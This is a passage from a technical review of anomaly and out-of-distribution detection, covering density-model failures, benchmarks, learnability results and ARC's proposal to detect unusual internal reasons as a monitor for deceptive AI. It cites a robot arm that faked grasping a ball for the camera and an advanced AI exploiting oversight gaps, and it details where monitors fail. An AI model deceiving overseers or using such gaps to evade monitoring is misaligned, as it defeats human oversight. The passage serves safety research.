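At a false positive rate of about 1%, the test using a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten. Averaging over a batch helps because individual densities vary a lot. But every batch came entirely from one dataset. One house number among nine ordinary photographs would shift the batch average only a tenth as far as ten would, so these results are weak evidence of how well a monitor would find one rare case.

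Larger batches don't help if the model assigns both sources the same densities. A PixelCNN trained on clothing gave typeset letters almost exactly the same densities as clothing, and the test flagged 1% of batches of 25 letters, a smaller share than it flagged of clothing batches. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the test flagged about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each.

### Backgrounds, smooth images and neighbouring pixels

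Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the problem in a model of DNA. They trained the model on 250-letter fragments from ten known classes of bacteria and tested it on sixty classes discovered later. The density it assigned depended heavily on the share of letters that were G or C, which is a poor guide to whether a fragment contains the patterns of a known class. The black background had a similar effect in the clothing pictures, where the share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with the log density. Handwritten digits are mostly black, so they could look probable to a model trained on clothing.

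Their remedy is a second model, trained on copies of the normal data in which they replaced some letters or pixel values at random. This destroys much of the specific structure but leaves the general statistics largely intact. The anomaly score compares the two models:

$$s_{\text{LR}}(x) = \log p_{\text{background}}(x) - \log p(x)$$

If both models handle the background equally well, its contribution cancels.

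Serrà and colleagues looked at complexity instead. They took images of random noise and averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour. The density rose as the images became simpler. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's log density and the size of its compressed file was below −0.9 across their datasets. An ordinary image compressor would therefore have detected anomalies about as well, or as badly, as the trained models. Their score subtracts the compressed size $L(x)$, also in bits per dimension:

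$$S(x) = -\tfrac{1}{D}\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 needs 0.59 bits per dimension to encode a single-colour image, and the compressor needs almost none. The score is the model's bits minus the compressor's, so the image scores about 0.6. If a normal photograph needs 3.5 bits per dimension with the model and 5 with the compressor, it scores −1.5, and the single-colour image now ranks as more anomalous. Since a compressor implies a probability for every file, the score is also a log ratio of two models' probabilities.

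| Normal data | Foreign data | Source and correction | AUROC, density alone | AUROC, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | Ren and colleagues, background model | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Ren and colleagues, background model | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Known bacteria | Bacteria discovered later | Ren and colleagues, background model | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Serrà and colleagues, compressed size (Glow) | 0.08 | 0.95 |
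| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Serrà and colleagues, compressed size (Glow) | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Serrà and colleagues, compressed size (PixelCNN++) | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Both corrections reverse the worst failures, but they help much less with foreign data that resemble the normal data. Even the 0.74 overstates performance, because Serrà and colleagues used training images as the normal examples. In that comparison, CIFAR-10's own test images scored 0.62, where 0.5 would be ideal. Ren and colleagues tuned their background model on other foreign data, though not on the anomalies in the final test. Choi, Yoon and colleagues later found in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) that methods that train a network on perturbed inputs fail on certain datasets.

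*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, 2020) traced the failure to flows learning correlations between nearby pixels and general ways of turning images into noise, neither of which is specific to the training images. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in almost any photograph, so a flow that relies on this similarity will assign high density to a picture of a house number and even higher density to one of a blank wall. Changes to the coupling layers, which transform one part of the image using another, pushed the flow towards learning what the images depict. This improved detection but lowered the density the flow assigned to normal images.

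### The same objects in different units

These repairs depend on there being a correct density to recover. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even an exact density would not determine which inputs are anomalous, because a density depends on how the data are represented.

Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides spread evenly between 1 and 3 cm. Described by side length, every cube has the same density, ½. Described by volume, a cube with side $s$ has density $\tfrac12/(3s^2)$, which is 1/6 for the smallest cubes and 1/54 for the largest. The large cubes now look nine times less normal, though nothing about them has changed. In general, for an invertible re-expression $f$,

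$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

so density falls wherever $f$ spreads points apart and rises wherever it squeezes them together.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for a density that is positive everywhere, a suitable change of coordinates can rank the points by density in almost any order. In two or more dimensions, it can even swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. Typicality tests have the same problem because they use the same densities. A change of coordinates that makes the density 1 everywhere makes every input equally typical.

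Nobody maliciously re-expresses data in practice, but the usual format of an image depends on cameras, processing and downsampling that nobody chose with anomaly detection in mind. In one example, nearly all pixels are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The blacks cover a region of colour space a thousand times larger than white does, so black and white have the same density. A perfect density model therefore flags the dark grey pixels but accepts the white ones, which are the ones a person would notice.

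The proofs cover continuous data. For text, where perplexity is used instead of density, Le Lan and Dinh point to a similar arbitrariness in how one splits the text into units. They consider ratios of two densities more promising, because re-expressing the data multiplies both by the same factor and leaves the ratio unchanged. That is a good argument for the background model and the compressor, but someone has to choose the second density, which amounts to guessing where anomalies come from.

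### Is the model simply wrong?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that a model trained on CIFAR-10 is in error when it gives house numbers a high density. They reason that one would never expect to find a house number among further images from the same source, however many were added, so the true density of house numbers is zero and remains zero however the data are re-expressed.

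A tiny error in the model could be enough to make foreign images look more probable than normal ones. Suppose there are a million possible normal images, all equally likely, and 10,000 foreign ones that never occur. A perfect model gives each normal image a probability of $10^{-6}$. A slightly worse model gives 1% of the total probability to the foreign images, so each normal image gets $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$ and each foreign one gets $10^{-6}$. This model ranks every foreign image above every normal one, even though only one in a hundred of its samples is foreign and the average log probability of normal images has dropped by only 0.01. Smooth images are plausibly such a small group, since far more combinations of pixels make a texture than a plain surface. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, however, that this is hard to verify for real datasets.

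On this view, typicality tests work because they compensate for a known error. If the model wrongly gives foreign images very high densities, flagging such densities helps. Zhang and colleagues also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. If a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is tossed a hundred times, the most probable sequence is all heads, but it isn't typical, because typical sequences have about 75 heads. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-heads sequence gives a set that is just as small and slightly more probable. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) had instead explained the failure by the mismatch between a model's typical set and its high-density region, which can exist even in a model without error.

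The disagreement comes down to whether the true density of house numbers is exactly zero, and Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody can test this. Le Lan and Dinh reply that the slightest Gaussian noise in the images would make it positive everywhere. The reply is correct but doesn't fully meet the objection, because a density can be positive and still far too small to explain a gap of 3,300 bits in the wrong direction. Model error therefore seems to me the wrong thing to rule out, and

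 it probably accounts for much of the house-number result.

A model that fits its data better does not always detect anomalies better. Zhang and colleagues used one trained Glow model as the true distribution, so that they knew the exact density, and briefly trained a second Glow on 40,000 samples from the first. The true density detected celebrity faces with an AUROC of 0.96, and the poorer copy with 0.98. They describe this as an odd consequence of letting normal and out-of-distribution data overlap. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score. In its experiments, detection steadily improved as the Gaussian's fit to ImageNet activations was made steadily worse. Newer kinds of model have not removed the problem either. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising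 Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

Both sides of the dispute agree that a detector needs some assumption about the anomalies. Zhang and colleagues prove that any score computed from single inputs, even one that uses the exact density of the normal data, does no better than chance on some other data sources. For example, moving every sample from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian onto a diagonal line, while keeping its distance from the centre, makes a difference that is obvious in a plot. But the density depends only on that distance, so the scores have the same distribution as before and the AUROC is 0.5.

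## What the benchmarks measured, 2021 to 2026

No detector works against every possible source of anomalies, so each benchmark tests how often detectors catch anomalies from a chosen set of sources. Benchmarks usually still follow Hendrycks and Gimpel's design, in which the detector must distinguish a classifier's own test images from images of other things.

The results depend heavily on how much the out-of-distribution (OOD) data differ from the normal data. If the normal data are pictures of animals, a far-OOD test might use house numbers, and a near-OOD test might use another animal species. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, noted that with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, several detectors already had an AUROC close to 0.99 against house numbers, but the best result against CIFAR-10 was about 0.85. CIFAR-10's cars and cats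 resemble images in CIFAR-100, which includes pickup trucks and leopards. Near-OOD results are more relevant to a tripwire, because a model that misbehaves during ordinary work may differ very little from one that doesn't.

### Large pretrained models

Fort and colleagues raised that AUROC from 0.85 to 0.96. They started with a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Other researchers had pretrained it on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 categories. Fort and colleagues trained it further on CIFAR-100 and scored images by Mahalanobis distance. Even the maximum softmax probability reached 0.92. They also sorted a sample of the images themselves and estimated their own AUROC at 0.96, but their task was easier because they had to remember the ten foreign classes instead of the hundred normal ones.

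Providing one example image per foreign class raised the AUROC to 0.987, and providing ten per class raised it to 0.995. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, reached 0.948 when given only the names of the foreign classes.

However, ImageNet-21k includes cats, ships and aeroplanes, so the network had already learned to recognise things that the test treats as unfamiliar. The labels seem to have helped, since a transformer pretrained on images without labels reached 0.89, compared with 0.93 for a version pretrained with labels that was about equally accurate on CIFAR-100. The experiment shows that a network with broad knowledge can detect when an image falls outside its narrow task. It is weaker evidence that a network can detect anomalies that are also missing from its pretraining data.

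Detection also depends on which data is treated as normal. When Fort and colleagues swapped the two datasets, so that CIFAR-10 was normal and CIFAR-100 foreign, the AUROC rose from 0.96 to 0.985 for their best transformer and from 0.82 to 0.96 for one network of an older design. A plausible reason is that a foreign image is more likely to resemble one of a hundred normal classes than one of ten. If so, detection should be harder for a general-purpose assistant, whose normal work covers almost every subject.

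### OpenOOD and the missing winner

For years, each paper on OOD detection chose its own datasets, which made results hard to compare. OpenOOD, a shared test platform, began to fix this in 2022. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) extended it in *OpenOOD v1.5* to forty methods and four sets of normal data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They tuned the detectors on OOD images from categories that do not appear in the test, which the original ODIN and Mahalanobis papers did not do.

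For CIFAR-10, the near group contains CIFAR-100 and small ImageNet pictures, and the far group contains digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near group contains NINCO and SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images in 980 categories, and the far group contains images of plants, textures and miscellaneous objects. It is unclear what counts as near when there are a thousand normal classes, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet test sets by how well detectors did on them, which makes near OOD harder than far OOD on ImageNet by construction.

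The table gives OpenOOD v1.5 AUROCs for the methods described earlier and for ASH, which trims and rescales activations before computing an energy score.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| ODIN | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
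| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.95 | 0.96 | not tested | not tested |

No method did best on every dataset. Among those that leave the classifier unchanged, nearest neighbours did best on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 but worse than the simple softmax score on ImageNet. ASH had the best ImageNet results in the table but the worst on CIFAR-10. Seven years of research had raised AUROC on near-OOD images for ImageNet by only 0.02 over the 2016 baseline. The best combination in the study, ASH applied to a network trained on distorted and remixed copies of its images, reached 0.82.

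With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, outlier exposure had the highest near-OOD score, 0.88. It scored only 0.81 on far-OOD images, where several methods that use no outliers did better. Zhang and colleagues note that its training outliers resembled one of the near-OOD test sets. This qualifies the earlier finding that training outliers need not resemble the anomalies.

They also found that transformers trained only on ImageNet had no clear advantage over older networks. A network that used DINOv2, a model pretrained without labels on a much larger collection of images, did better in every comparison than one trained only on ImageNet's labels. So the transformer design alone probably doesn't explain the improvement that Fort and colleagues found.

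### Errors in the test sets

A benchmark can also count a correct decision as a miss, because some pictures in the foreign set may contain objects from a normal class, which a good detector will accept. Suppose a detector accepts 10% of truly foreign images and 95% of normal ones, and a fifth of the images in the foreign set are actually normal. Its measured acceptance rate for foreign images will be $0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 95\% = 27\%$, nearly three times the true rate of 10%.

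Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, found images of objects from normal classes in widely used out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet. Such images made up more than half of some sets, according to Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*. Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO as a replacement, with 5,879 images that they checked by hand. On clean data, many detectors worked better than researchers had thought. But many combinations of detector and classifier failed very simple tests.

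A mistake in the normal data can do more damage. Balachandran, an independent researcher, tested a detector on scanned documents and got an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. He had designated memos as the foreign class, but the model had been trained on memos and they were still in the data that defined normal, so the detector ranked them as normal. After he removed them and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. For Mahalanobis distance on the model's activations, it rose from 0.555 to 0.937. His test for the same fault flagged one of 24 standard dataset pairs, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which he attributes to the difficulty of that pair. The published benchmarks therefore appear free of this error, but a tripwire's trusted set could contain it.

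ImageNet's normal images also contain errors. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 2,597 of the 50,000 validation images, to which an earlier relabelling project had assigned none of the thousand classes. Annotators compared each image with similar normal classes, reverse image search results and a language model's description. They found 655 images (1.3% of the validation set) that clearly show something outside the thousand classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, that ImageNet labels as an electric ray. A perfect detector would flag all 655 and, under the original labels, have a false positive rate of 1.3%. ImageNet therefore can't be used to measure the much lower rates that a tripwire needs unless its labels are corrected.

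### Detection rates in 2026

Rozumnyi and colleagues turned the 655 images into a new benchmark and tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers. The next table gives results for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight. Recall is at a false positive rate of 5%, and each entry uses the best detector for that test set.

| Foreign images | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 98.8% | 0.998 |
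| Miscellaneous objects (OpenImage-O) | 94.2% | 0.988 |
| NINCO | 83.1% | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 81.2% | 0.962 |
| Textures | 78.8% | 0.941 |
| SSB-hard | 66.9% | 0.927 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 35.0% | 0.842 |

These numbers are far better than those from OpenOOD in 2023, but they overstate how well the detectors would do in practice. Someone who doesn't know which anomalies to expect can't choose the detector that works best on them. EVA02-L was also trained on ImageNet-21k before it was fine-tuned on ImageNet's thousand classes. SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD both take their images from ImageNet-21k, so the classifier had probably seen many of the categories that were meant to be unfamiliar. Labelling errors in the older sets lower the scores instead, because a detector loses recall when it accepts a normal image mislabelled as an anomaly.

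The new benchmark is deliberately hard. People had already accepted its images as members of ImageNet's classes, and over half the images show a close relative of the class on their label, such as another breed or a nearly identical instrument. The best recall for any of the eight classifiers was 35.6%. Six of the eight did best with a Mahalanobis score computed on activations scaled to length 1, or with the relative variant of that score. The original Mahalanobis score had been among the worst methods on ImageNet in 2023.

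Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that, like CLIP, match images to text. They asked a language model to name twenty close relatives of each normal class, then flagged images that matched those names better than the normal class names. This raised the best recall to about 49%. When they supplied the true names of the foreign objects instead, recall reached 94%, so the model could distinguish these objects when it had the right names to compare.

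Neither OpenOOD v1.5 nor the new benchmark reports recall at the false positive rates a tripwire would need, which are much lower than 5%.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar styles

In all the tests so far, the normal images look much like the training images. Real cameras also produce images with fog, snow and blur. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argue in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a good detector should flag new kinds of object but accept familiar ones under changed conditions, since the point of machine learning is to generalise beyond the training data.

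OpenOOD v1.5 has an ImageNet test whose normal images also include corrupted photographs, drawings and other renderings of familiar objects, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. Adding these to the normal images lowered most detectors' AUROC on near-OOD images by more than 0.10. For the maximum softmax probability, AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.61 on near-OOD images and from 0.85 to 0.72 on far-OOD images. The smallest near-OOD drop for any method was from 0.73 to 0.66.

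Detectors often react more strongly to a change of style than to a new kind of object. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compared images of familiar classes in altered styles with images of new classes at a similar visual distance from the training data, and found that detectors were better at flagging the altered styles. Catching most new objects with these detectors therefore also means flagging many familiar ones.

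Some of these flags may not be mistakes. Including the altered images lowered the classifier's accuracy on normal classes from 76% to 54%. A user who wants to know when to distrust the classifier might want a flag on a snowy photograph that the classifier gets wrong, even if the photograph shows an ordinary dog.

Deliberate small changes to an input can also mislead detectors.

### What normal examples alone can teach

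Poor results on hard images could mean that researchers haven't yet found the right score. In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues asked a more basic question, whether an algorithm trained only on normal examples can learn to detect foreign ones at all. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) developed the theory further. The theory uses the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which is used to study how much data an algorithm needs to come close to the best possible rule.

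Suppose an algorithm receives $n$ labelled normal examples and chooses a rule $h$ from a permitted set $H$. The rule assigns each input to a normal class or flags it as foreign. Test inputs are a mixture in which a share $\pi$ is foreign, and the algorithm does not know $\pi$. The error of the rule is

$$R_\pi(h) = (1-\pi)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \pi\,R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ are its errors on normal and foreign inputs. The task is learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best rule in $H$ as $n$ grows, at a single rate that holds for every normal source, foreign source and mixture under consideration.

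Because the algorithm doesn't know the mixture, the same rule has to be nearly the best for all of them. This is possible only if

$$\inf_{h\in H} R_\pi(h) = (1-\pi)\inf_{h\in H} R_{\text{in}}(h) + \pi\inf_{h\in H} R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

for every $\pi$ below 1. In other words, doing as well as possible on normal inputs must not conflict with doing as well as possible on foreign ones.

An overlap between the two sources breaks this condition. Suppose normal inputs are A or B, equally often, and the foreign source produces only B. A rule that accepts both A and B makes no errors on normal inputs, and a rule that flags B makes none on foreign inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. But if half of the test inputs are foreign, every rule errs on at least a quarter of all test inputs. The best rule flags B, which wrongly rejects the normal Bs. If only a tenth of the inputs are foreign, the best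 rule accepts B instead. The normal examples are the same in both cases, so the algorithm cannot learn from them which rule to choose, however many it is given.

No algorithm can learn to detect foreign inputs if they may come from any source, because some possible sources overlap with the normal data. This holds for any set of rules that offers a real choice about what to flag. The task can be learnable under stronger assumptions, for example if foreign and normal data never overlap and there are only finitely many possible inputs. An algorithm can then flag everything it hasn't seen before, because with enough examples it will have seen nearly all the normal inputs. That doesn't work for photographs, since almost every new photograph differs from all earlier ones. The detector has to judge by resemblance, and whether this succeeds depends on where the foreign images lie relative to the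 normal ones.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They drop the requirement of a single rate and let the number of examples needed depend on the particular sources, which turns several of the negative results positive. This change doesn't help with inputs A and B, because there the algorithm lacks information about the foreign source, and more normal examples don't supply it.

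### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

The learnability results concern what any algorithm could do with normal examples, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Yucen Lily Li and colleagues, examines what existing detectors compute. Detectors that use distances between activations measure how much the network's internal response differs from its responses in training. Detectors that use confidence measure how unsure the network is about which normal label to assign. Neither type tests whether the input came from a different source, and Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the scores can fix this.

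In one experiment, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. It had never needed to tell cats from dogs, and its activations for the two largely overlapped. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than chance. An out-of-distribution input can therefore produce activations similar to those for training inputs.

Confidence is an unreliable sign of unfamiliar input because classifiers can be unsure about normal inputs and confident about foreign ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and a classifier is reasonably unsure which one to name. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with foreign images, confidence-based scores had AUROCs of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about normal images. In a language test, a model trained to judge whether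 one sentence follows from another was highly confident on two other datasets. As a result, at a false positive rate of 5%, detectors caught less than 5% of one dataset and less than 8% of the other, when flagging texts at random would have caught 5%.

The paper estimates how much of the problem lies in the activations by training a linear classifier on examples of both normal and foreign activations. Real detectors don't have examples of the foreign activations, so the paper treats the classifier's AUROC as a ceiling for detectors that use the same activations. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the ceiling against ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95. Existing detectors scored lower still, mainly because most directions in the activations are irrelevant to any given kind of anomaly and only add noise. Using knowledge of the anomalies to keep the most relevant directions raised the Mahalanobis detector's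 AUROC by more than 0.10 on average, but the directions that helped with one foreign dataset made detection worse on others.

Li and colleagues also examine the usual remedies. Outlier exposure made a CIFAR-10 classifier more than 10% less accurate on altered images of familiar objects. Some researchers instead measure how uncertain a network is about its own parameters. But more normal data reduces this uncertainty without making foreign inputs any less foreign, so detection gets worse. Others add an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It classified bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

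What a detector should estimate, they argue, is the probability that an input is foreign. By Bayes' rule, this increases with the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{foreign})}{p(x \mid \text{normal})}$$

Even an exact density for normal inputs is not enough to build the best detector. Suppose that normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalous inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that flags inputs with a low normal density flags both tails and has an AUROC of 0.86. Flagging only high values raises the AUROC to 0.92, but choosing that detector requires knowing that the anomalies lie to the right.

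One reply to this critique is that nobody can compute the numerator of the ratio without assuming something about the anomalies, so any detector that learns only from normal data must use a substitute criterion. The substitute can still be useful if it agrees with the ideal criterion often enough, and the 83% recall on NINCO shows that the two can agree quite often. The ceiling measured by Li and colleagues also suggests that large networks usually contain most of the information needed, even when a general-purpose distance fails to extract it.

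Users also don't always need to know where an input comes from. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system used at night, when the objects may be familiar but performance could be expected to suffer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) counts an input as out-of-distribution if the model doesn't cover it, which includes anything it failed to learn in training, such as a traffic sign. Under that definition, unusual activations can be a useful warning even when the input comes from a familiar source. A model that is confident on a new dataset may also be right. SNLI, one of the two datasets in the language test, has the same task and the same three labels as the training data, so a detector that doesn't flag its inputs may do no harm.

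The reply works less well for the dogs. When a network classifies a dog as a cat, the image is outside what the network covers by any definition, but the activations look ordinary. If the network never learned to distinguish dogs from cats, no threshold on those activations will separate them.

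## The 2022 proposal to flag unusual reasons inside a model

In November 2022, ARC proposed a method for cases where a model registers a difference internally but its output doesn't show it. This is different from the case where a network never learned to tell dogs from cats, so its activations may not reveal that a dog is an anomaly. Paul Christiano wrote the post, which describes joint work with Mark Xu. Their larger aim was "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it has inferred about the world, even when people can't check the answer themselves.

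In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on ARC's research, Neyman (2023) gives a simple example of a misleading output. OpenAI researchers tried to train a robot arm to grasp a yellow ball, but it learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. A second camera at another angle would have revealed this. But a sufficiently advanced AI could learn to exploit gaps in any system of oversight, and then success and successful deception would look the same from outside. Neyman hopes that the AI's activations differ systematically between the two.

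### Why the diamond appears on camera

ARC's example of a diamond in a vault is the same problem in a form that is easier to analyse. In the trusted set, where the diamond really is in the vault, the model predicts millions of pixels that form an image of a diamond. The predicted views from different angles agree, and the diamond's position and shape hardly change over time. Random pixels would almost never produce this pattern, so it needs an explanation.

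One explanation is that developers trained the model to match reality, and real diamonds stay where they are. ARC sets this aside because, once training ends, the weights alone determine what the model predicts. ARC wants an explanation of how these weights produce the pattern from inputs of this kind. For a model that simulates physics in detail, the explanation might be that light reflects off atoms in a stable arrangement, so each frame looks like the one before.

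That account fails when the robber swaps in a fake, and Christiano argues that it would fail even if the fake were a perfect copy. The arrangement of atoms normally lasts because small disturbances are too weak to change it. The robbery was an enormous disturbance that someone engineered to leave the same arrangement behind. If a robber's actions left the diamond on camera for the normal reason, Christiano thinks we could plausibly define those actions as "not stealing the diamond".

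### How much the normal reasons explain

In the abstract version, a function $f$ turns each input into a number. It combines the model with some property of its output, such as whether the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On the trusted set $D$, $f$ varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$. Given a new input $x^*$, the question is how much of

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the same reasons that make $f$ vary on $D$.

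Suppose that $f(x) = u(x) + v(x)$, where two parts of the network compute $u$ and $v$. On the trusted set, $u$ and $v$ have mean zero, are uncorrelated, and have variances of 0.99 and 0.01, so $u$ accounts for 99% of the variance in $f$. One new input has $u = 0$ and $v = 1$. Its output of 1 is ordinary, about one standard deviation from the mean, but all of it comes from the part that normally contributes about 0.1. A second input has $u = 5$ and $v = 0$. Its output is extreme, but it comes from the part that usually drives $f$. A detector that used only the output would flag the second input. Mahalanobis distance on $u$ and $v$ would flag both, at distances of 10 and about 5, though only the first is unusual in the sense ARC asked about.

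More natural examples come from language models. A model may write that one event occurred at 12:03 and another at 12:04 because it judged that they were a minute apart, or because it judged that the second was scheduled for almost exactly 24 hours after the first. It may also write a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong, either because the model doesn't know the answer or because it thinks the character doesn't. ARC lists such pairs as test problems, in which a detector learns from cases with one reason and has to flag cases with the other, even though the text can look completely normal in both.

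Neyman names two problems with simply looking for outliers among the activations. At least in its naive form, the search gives every direction in activation space equal weight, although some directions affect the model's behaviour far more than others. It might also work only if the anomaly is a linear function of the activations, and he notes that the feature that matters might instead be, for example, the product of three activations.

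A small calculation shows how such a feature can escape a detector. Let three activations each be $+1$ or $-1$. On the trusted set their product is always $+1$, and the four combinations that allow this are equally common. On anomalies the product is $-1$, again with four equally common combinations. In both groups, each activation averages zero and no two are correlated. The Mahalanobis distance is therefore $\sqrt{3}$ for every input, and the detector can only guess, while the product separates the groups perfectly. (Nearest neighbours would also succeed here, because the anomalous combinations never occur in the trusted set.)

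Neyman describes ARC's plan as a search for features that causally explain why the model earns a high reward on $D$. The detector then uses only those features to predict the reward on $x^*$. If they predict the high reward that the model actually gets, the case is normal. Otherwise, something else produced the reward, and the detector raises a flag.

### Leaving out the rare reasons

A real network may have a thousand different heuristics that keep a diamond stable on camera. Some may be bad, such as tampering with the sensors, and nobody knows which. Even if the trusted set contains no actual tampering, the best explanation of the model's predictions may include a small probability of tampering. But developers who prepare the trusted set carefully may be confident that all the bad reasons together account for less than some small share $\varepsilon$ of it.

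ARC builds its test on that one number. In the simplest setting, there are $N$ separate reasons, and reason $k$ produces the pattern with probability $p_k$ on the trusted set. A set $S$ of reasons is "plausibly good" if it explains nearly all of the pattern:

$$\sum_{k\in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k$$

Write $r_k(x)$ for the share of the effect on a new input $x$ that is due to reason $k$. The test finds the plausibly good set that explains the new case worst:

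$$m(x) = \min_{S\ \text{plausibly good}}\ \sum_{k\in S} r_k(x)$$

If $m(x)$ is low, the trusted set doesn't rule out that all the reasons at work on $x$ are bad, so the test treats $x$ as abnormal.

Suppose that in 90% of trusted cases the diamond appears on camera because nobody tried to steal it. In 9% a guard stopped a robber, and in 1% a robber stole the diamond and hid the theft by tampering with the cameras. The developers don't know what these three reasons are, only that their weights are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The table shows which sets of reasons qualify as plausibly good.

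| Reasons in the set | Share explained | Plausibly good at $\varepsilon = 0.02$ | Plausibly good at $\varepsilon = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| No robbery, guard | 0.99 | Yes | Yes |
| No robbery, tampering | 0.91 | No | Yes |
| No robbery | 0.90 | No | Yes |
| Guard, tampering | 0.10 | No | No |

At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, every plausibly good set includes the first two reasons, but one set omits tampering. If a new case is due to tampering alone, that set explains none of it, so $m(x) = 0$ and the test flags the case. A case due to the guard has $m(x) = 1$ and passes. At $\varepsilon = 0.10$, some plausibly good sets also omit the guard, so the test flags his successes too. It then flags 10% of all cases like those in the trusted set. At $\varepsilon = 0.005$, it flags nothing, because every plausibly good set includes tampering.

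With separate reasons, the test flags a reason exactly when its share of the trusted set is at most $\varepsilon$. To catch every bad reason and spare every good one, $\varepsilon$ must be at least the share of the most common bad reason and less than the share of the rarest good one. There may be no such value. Christiano gives an extreme example in which a billion equally important forms of object permanence keep the diamond on camera and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion. Each case relies on just one form, and the test can't distinguish any single form from tampering, so it would flag everything. He considers this kind of false alarm manageable. Developers could make $\varepsilon$ smaller, which requires a cleaner trusted set, or have the AI propose plans that succeed for the usual mix of reasons.

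In his interview with Filan, Xu gave a related argument that false alarms should be rare. If a million trusted cases come from the same source as the new ones, any reason that occurs much more often than once in a million should already have appeared. A detector could then flag every case with a new reason and still have a false positive rate of around one in a million. This holds for any one reason, but the false alarms from many rare reasons can add up. If 10,000 of the million trusted cases each rest on a reason that appears only once, a standard statistical estimate is that about 1% of new cases will rest on a reason that hasn't appeared at all. The false positive rate therefore depends on how finely the explanation divides up the model's reasoning.

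The test also needs limits on which parts of an explanation it may leave out. For a messy network, ARC replaces the sets of reasons with "sub-explanations", which keep some of the full explanation's mechanisms and ignore others. Christiano says choosing a sub-explanation has to resemble choosing terms from a sum. If a sub-explanation could pick out individual cases as a classifier does, one would always exist that covered the whole trusted set and left out the new input, so the test would flag every new input.

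### What counts as an explanation

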